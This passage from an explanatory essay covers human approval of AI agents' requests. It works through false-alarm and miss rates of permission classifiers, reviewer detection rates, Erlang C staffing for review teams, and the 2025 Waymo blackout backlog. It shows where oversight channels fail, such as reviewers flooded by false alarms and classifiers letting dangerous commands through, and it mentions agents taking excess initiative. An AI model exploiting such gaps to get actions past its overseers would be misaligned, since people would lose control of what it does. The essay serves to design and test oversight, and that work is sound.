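Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions, and their checks miss 17% of real changes of goal and raise a false alarm on 0.4% of the other actions. Anthropic measured these rates for its permission classifier. They are only stand-ins here, because they measure excess initiative rather than changes of goal.

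| Real changes per 1,000 actions | True requests | False requests | Share of requests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.6 | 3.9 | 81% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 17% |

The checks are equally accurate in every row. With one real change, the manager gets almost five needless requests for each real one, and she may reasonably come to expect the next one to be needless too. Catching every real change would raise the share of requests that are real from 17% to only 20%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 29%.

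A company therefore needs to know how often its goals really change before it can say whether 0.4% is a good false-alarm rate. It can estimate this by having someone read a random sample of completed tasks from start to finish.

A request only gives the reviewer a chance to stop an unwanted change. The share of unwanted changes that the whole channel stops is

(1 − miss rate) × reviewer's detection rate.

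If 83% of unwanted changes reach the manager and she spots 70% of those, the channel stops 58% of all unwanted changes (0.83 × 0.70). Perfect checks would raise this to 70% and a perfect review would raise it to 83%, so with these figures the company should improve the review first. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the channel would stop 11%.

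Multiplying the rates assumes that the reviewer is about as good with the cases the checks raise as with any others. That was roughly true in Anthropic's study, where the testers stopped 14.6% of the commands the classifier also blocked. But they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so people reviewing after the software may add little protection against its mistakes.

### How many people it takes

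Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each agent sends 1.5 requests an hour, and each request takes four minutes to answer. That makes 60 requests and 240 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy four people. If a fifth of the requests were real, handling the false alarms would take the equivalent of more than three people working full time.

Four people can't keep up in practice. Requests arrive irregularly, so the team is sometimes idle, and with no slack it can't make up that time when several requests arrive together. The queue therefore keeps growing. With five people, the average wait before someone starts on a request is about two minutes, and with six it is about half a minute.

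The same thing happens in reverse when a company adds agents without adding people. The next table applies Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, to a team of five. It assumes that requests arrive independently, that answering times vary around an average of four minutes, and that anyone on the team can answer any request.

| Agents | Share of the team's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
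| 40 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 48 | 96% | 18 minutes |
| 49 | 98% | 38 minutes |
| 50 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 40 agents to 49 increases the work by less than a quarter but makes the wait about 17 times as long. A manager who looks only at how busy her team is could easily mistake being busy 98% of the time for efficiency.

Four minutes is also optimistic for a real change of goal. The decision about B's contract takes half an hour. If just three of the 60 requests each hour took that long, the work would come to 318 minutes an hour, more than five people can do. Specialised authority makes the delays worse. If only the finance director may approve a two-year commitment, the request has to wait for the director even when the other four people are idle.

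### When every system asks at once

The queueing formula also assumes that agents' requests are independent of one another. That assumption failed for Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. The cars began stopping in the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported the next day.

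According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to continue. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

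SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a fuller account of the damage in its summary of a 2 March public hearing. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo's explanation is plausible. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But the explanation may be incomplete, because the power cut also took out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and some cars may have had trouble reaching anyone. Outsiders can't easily check, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how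 many remote workers it has for each car.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It hadn't changed the rule as its fleet grew. After the blackout, the company began updating its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By March it had also adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It didn't say when it would be able to answer faster.

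Giving the cars more information seems the best of these changes, because it reduces the number of questions instead of adding people to answer them. But it also removes a human check, so Waymo has to be right that the cars can manage without it.

An office could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 40 departments each have an agent renewing a contract with A, and A withdraws the product. The agents send 40 requests within minutes, on top of the usual 60 an hour. A team of five can answer only 15 more than usual each hour, so it needs two hours and 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

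Most of those requests contain the same information. A program could group them by cause and assign one person to call A and ask for an exception, which might settle all 40. If A refuses, each department still has to decide for itself, since one may need the software for payroll while another is about to stop using it.

The order of answers matters too. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. In the office, the team should first answer any agent whose paused work is holding up the rest.

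A company can rehearse this by planting the same change in every agent's test task at once. It should measure how long the last agent waits for an answer, and check that each one reaches a safe hold in the meantime. A car, for example, should leave the traffic lane before it stops to wait.
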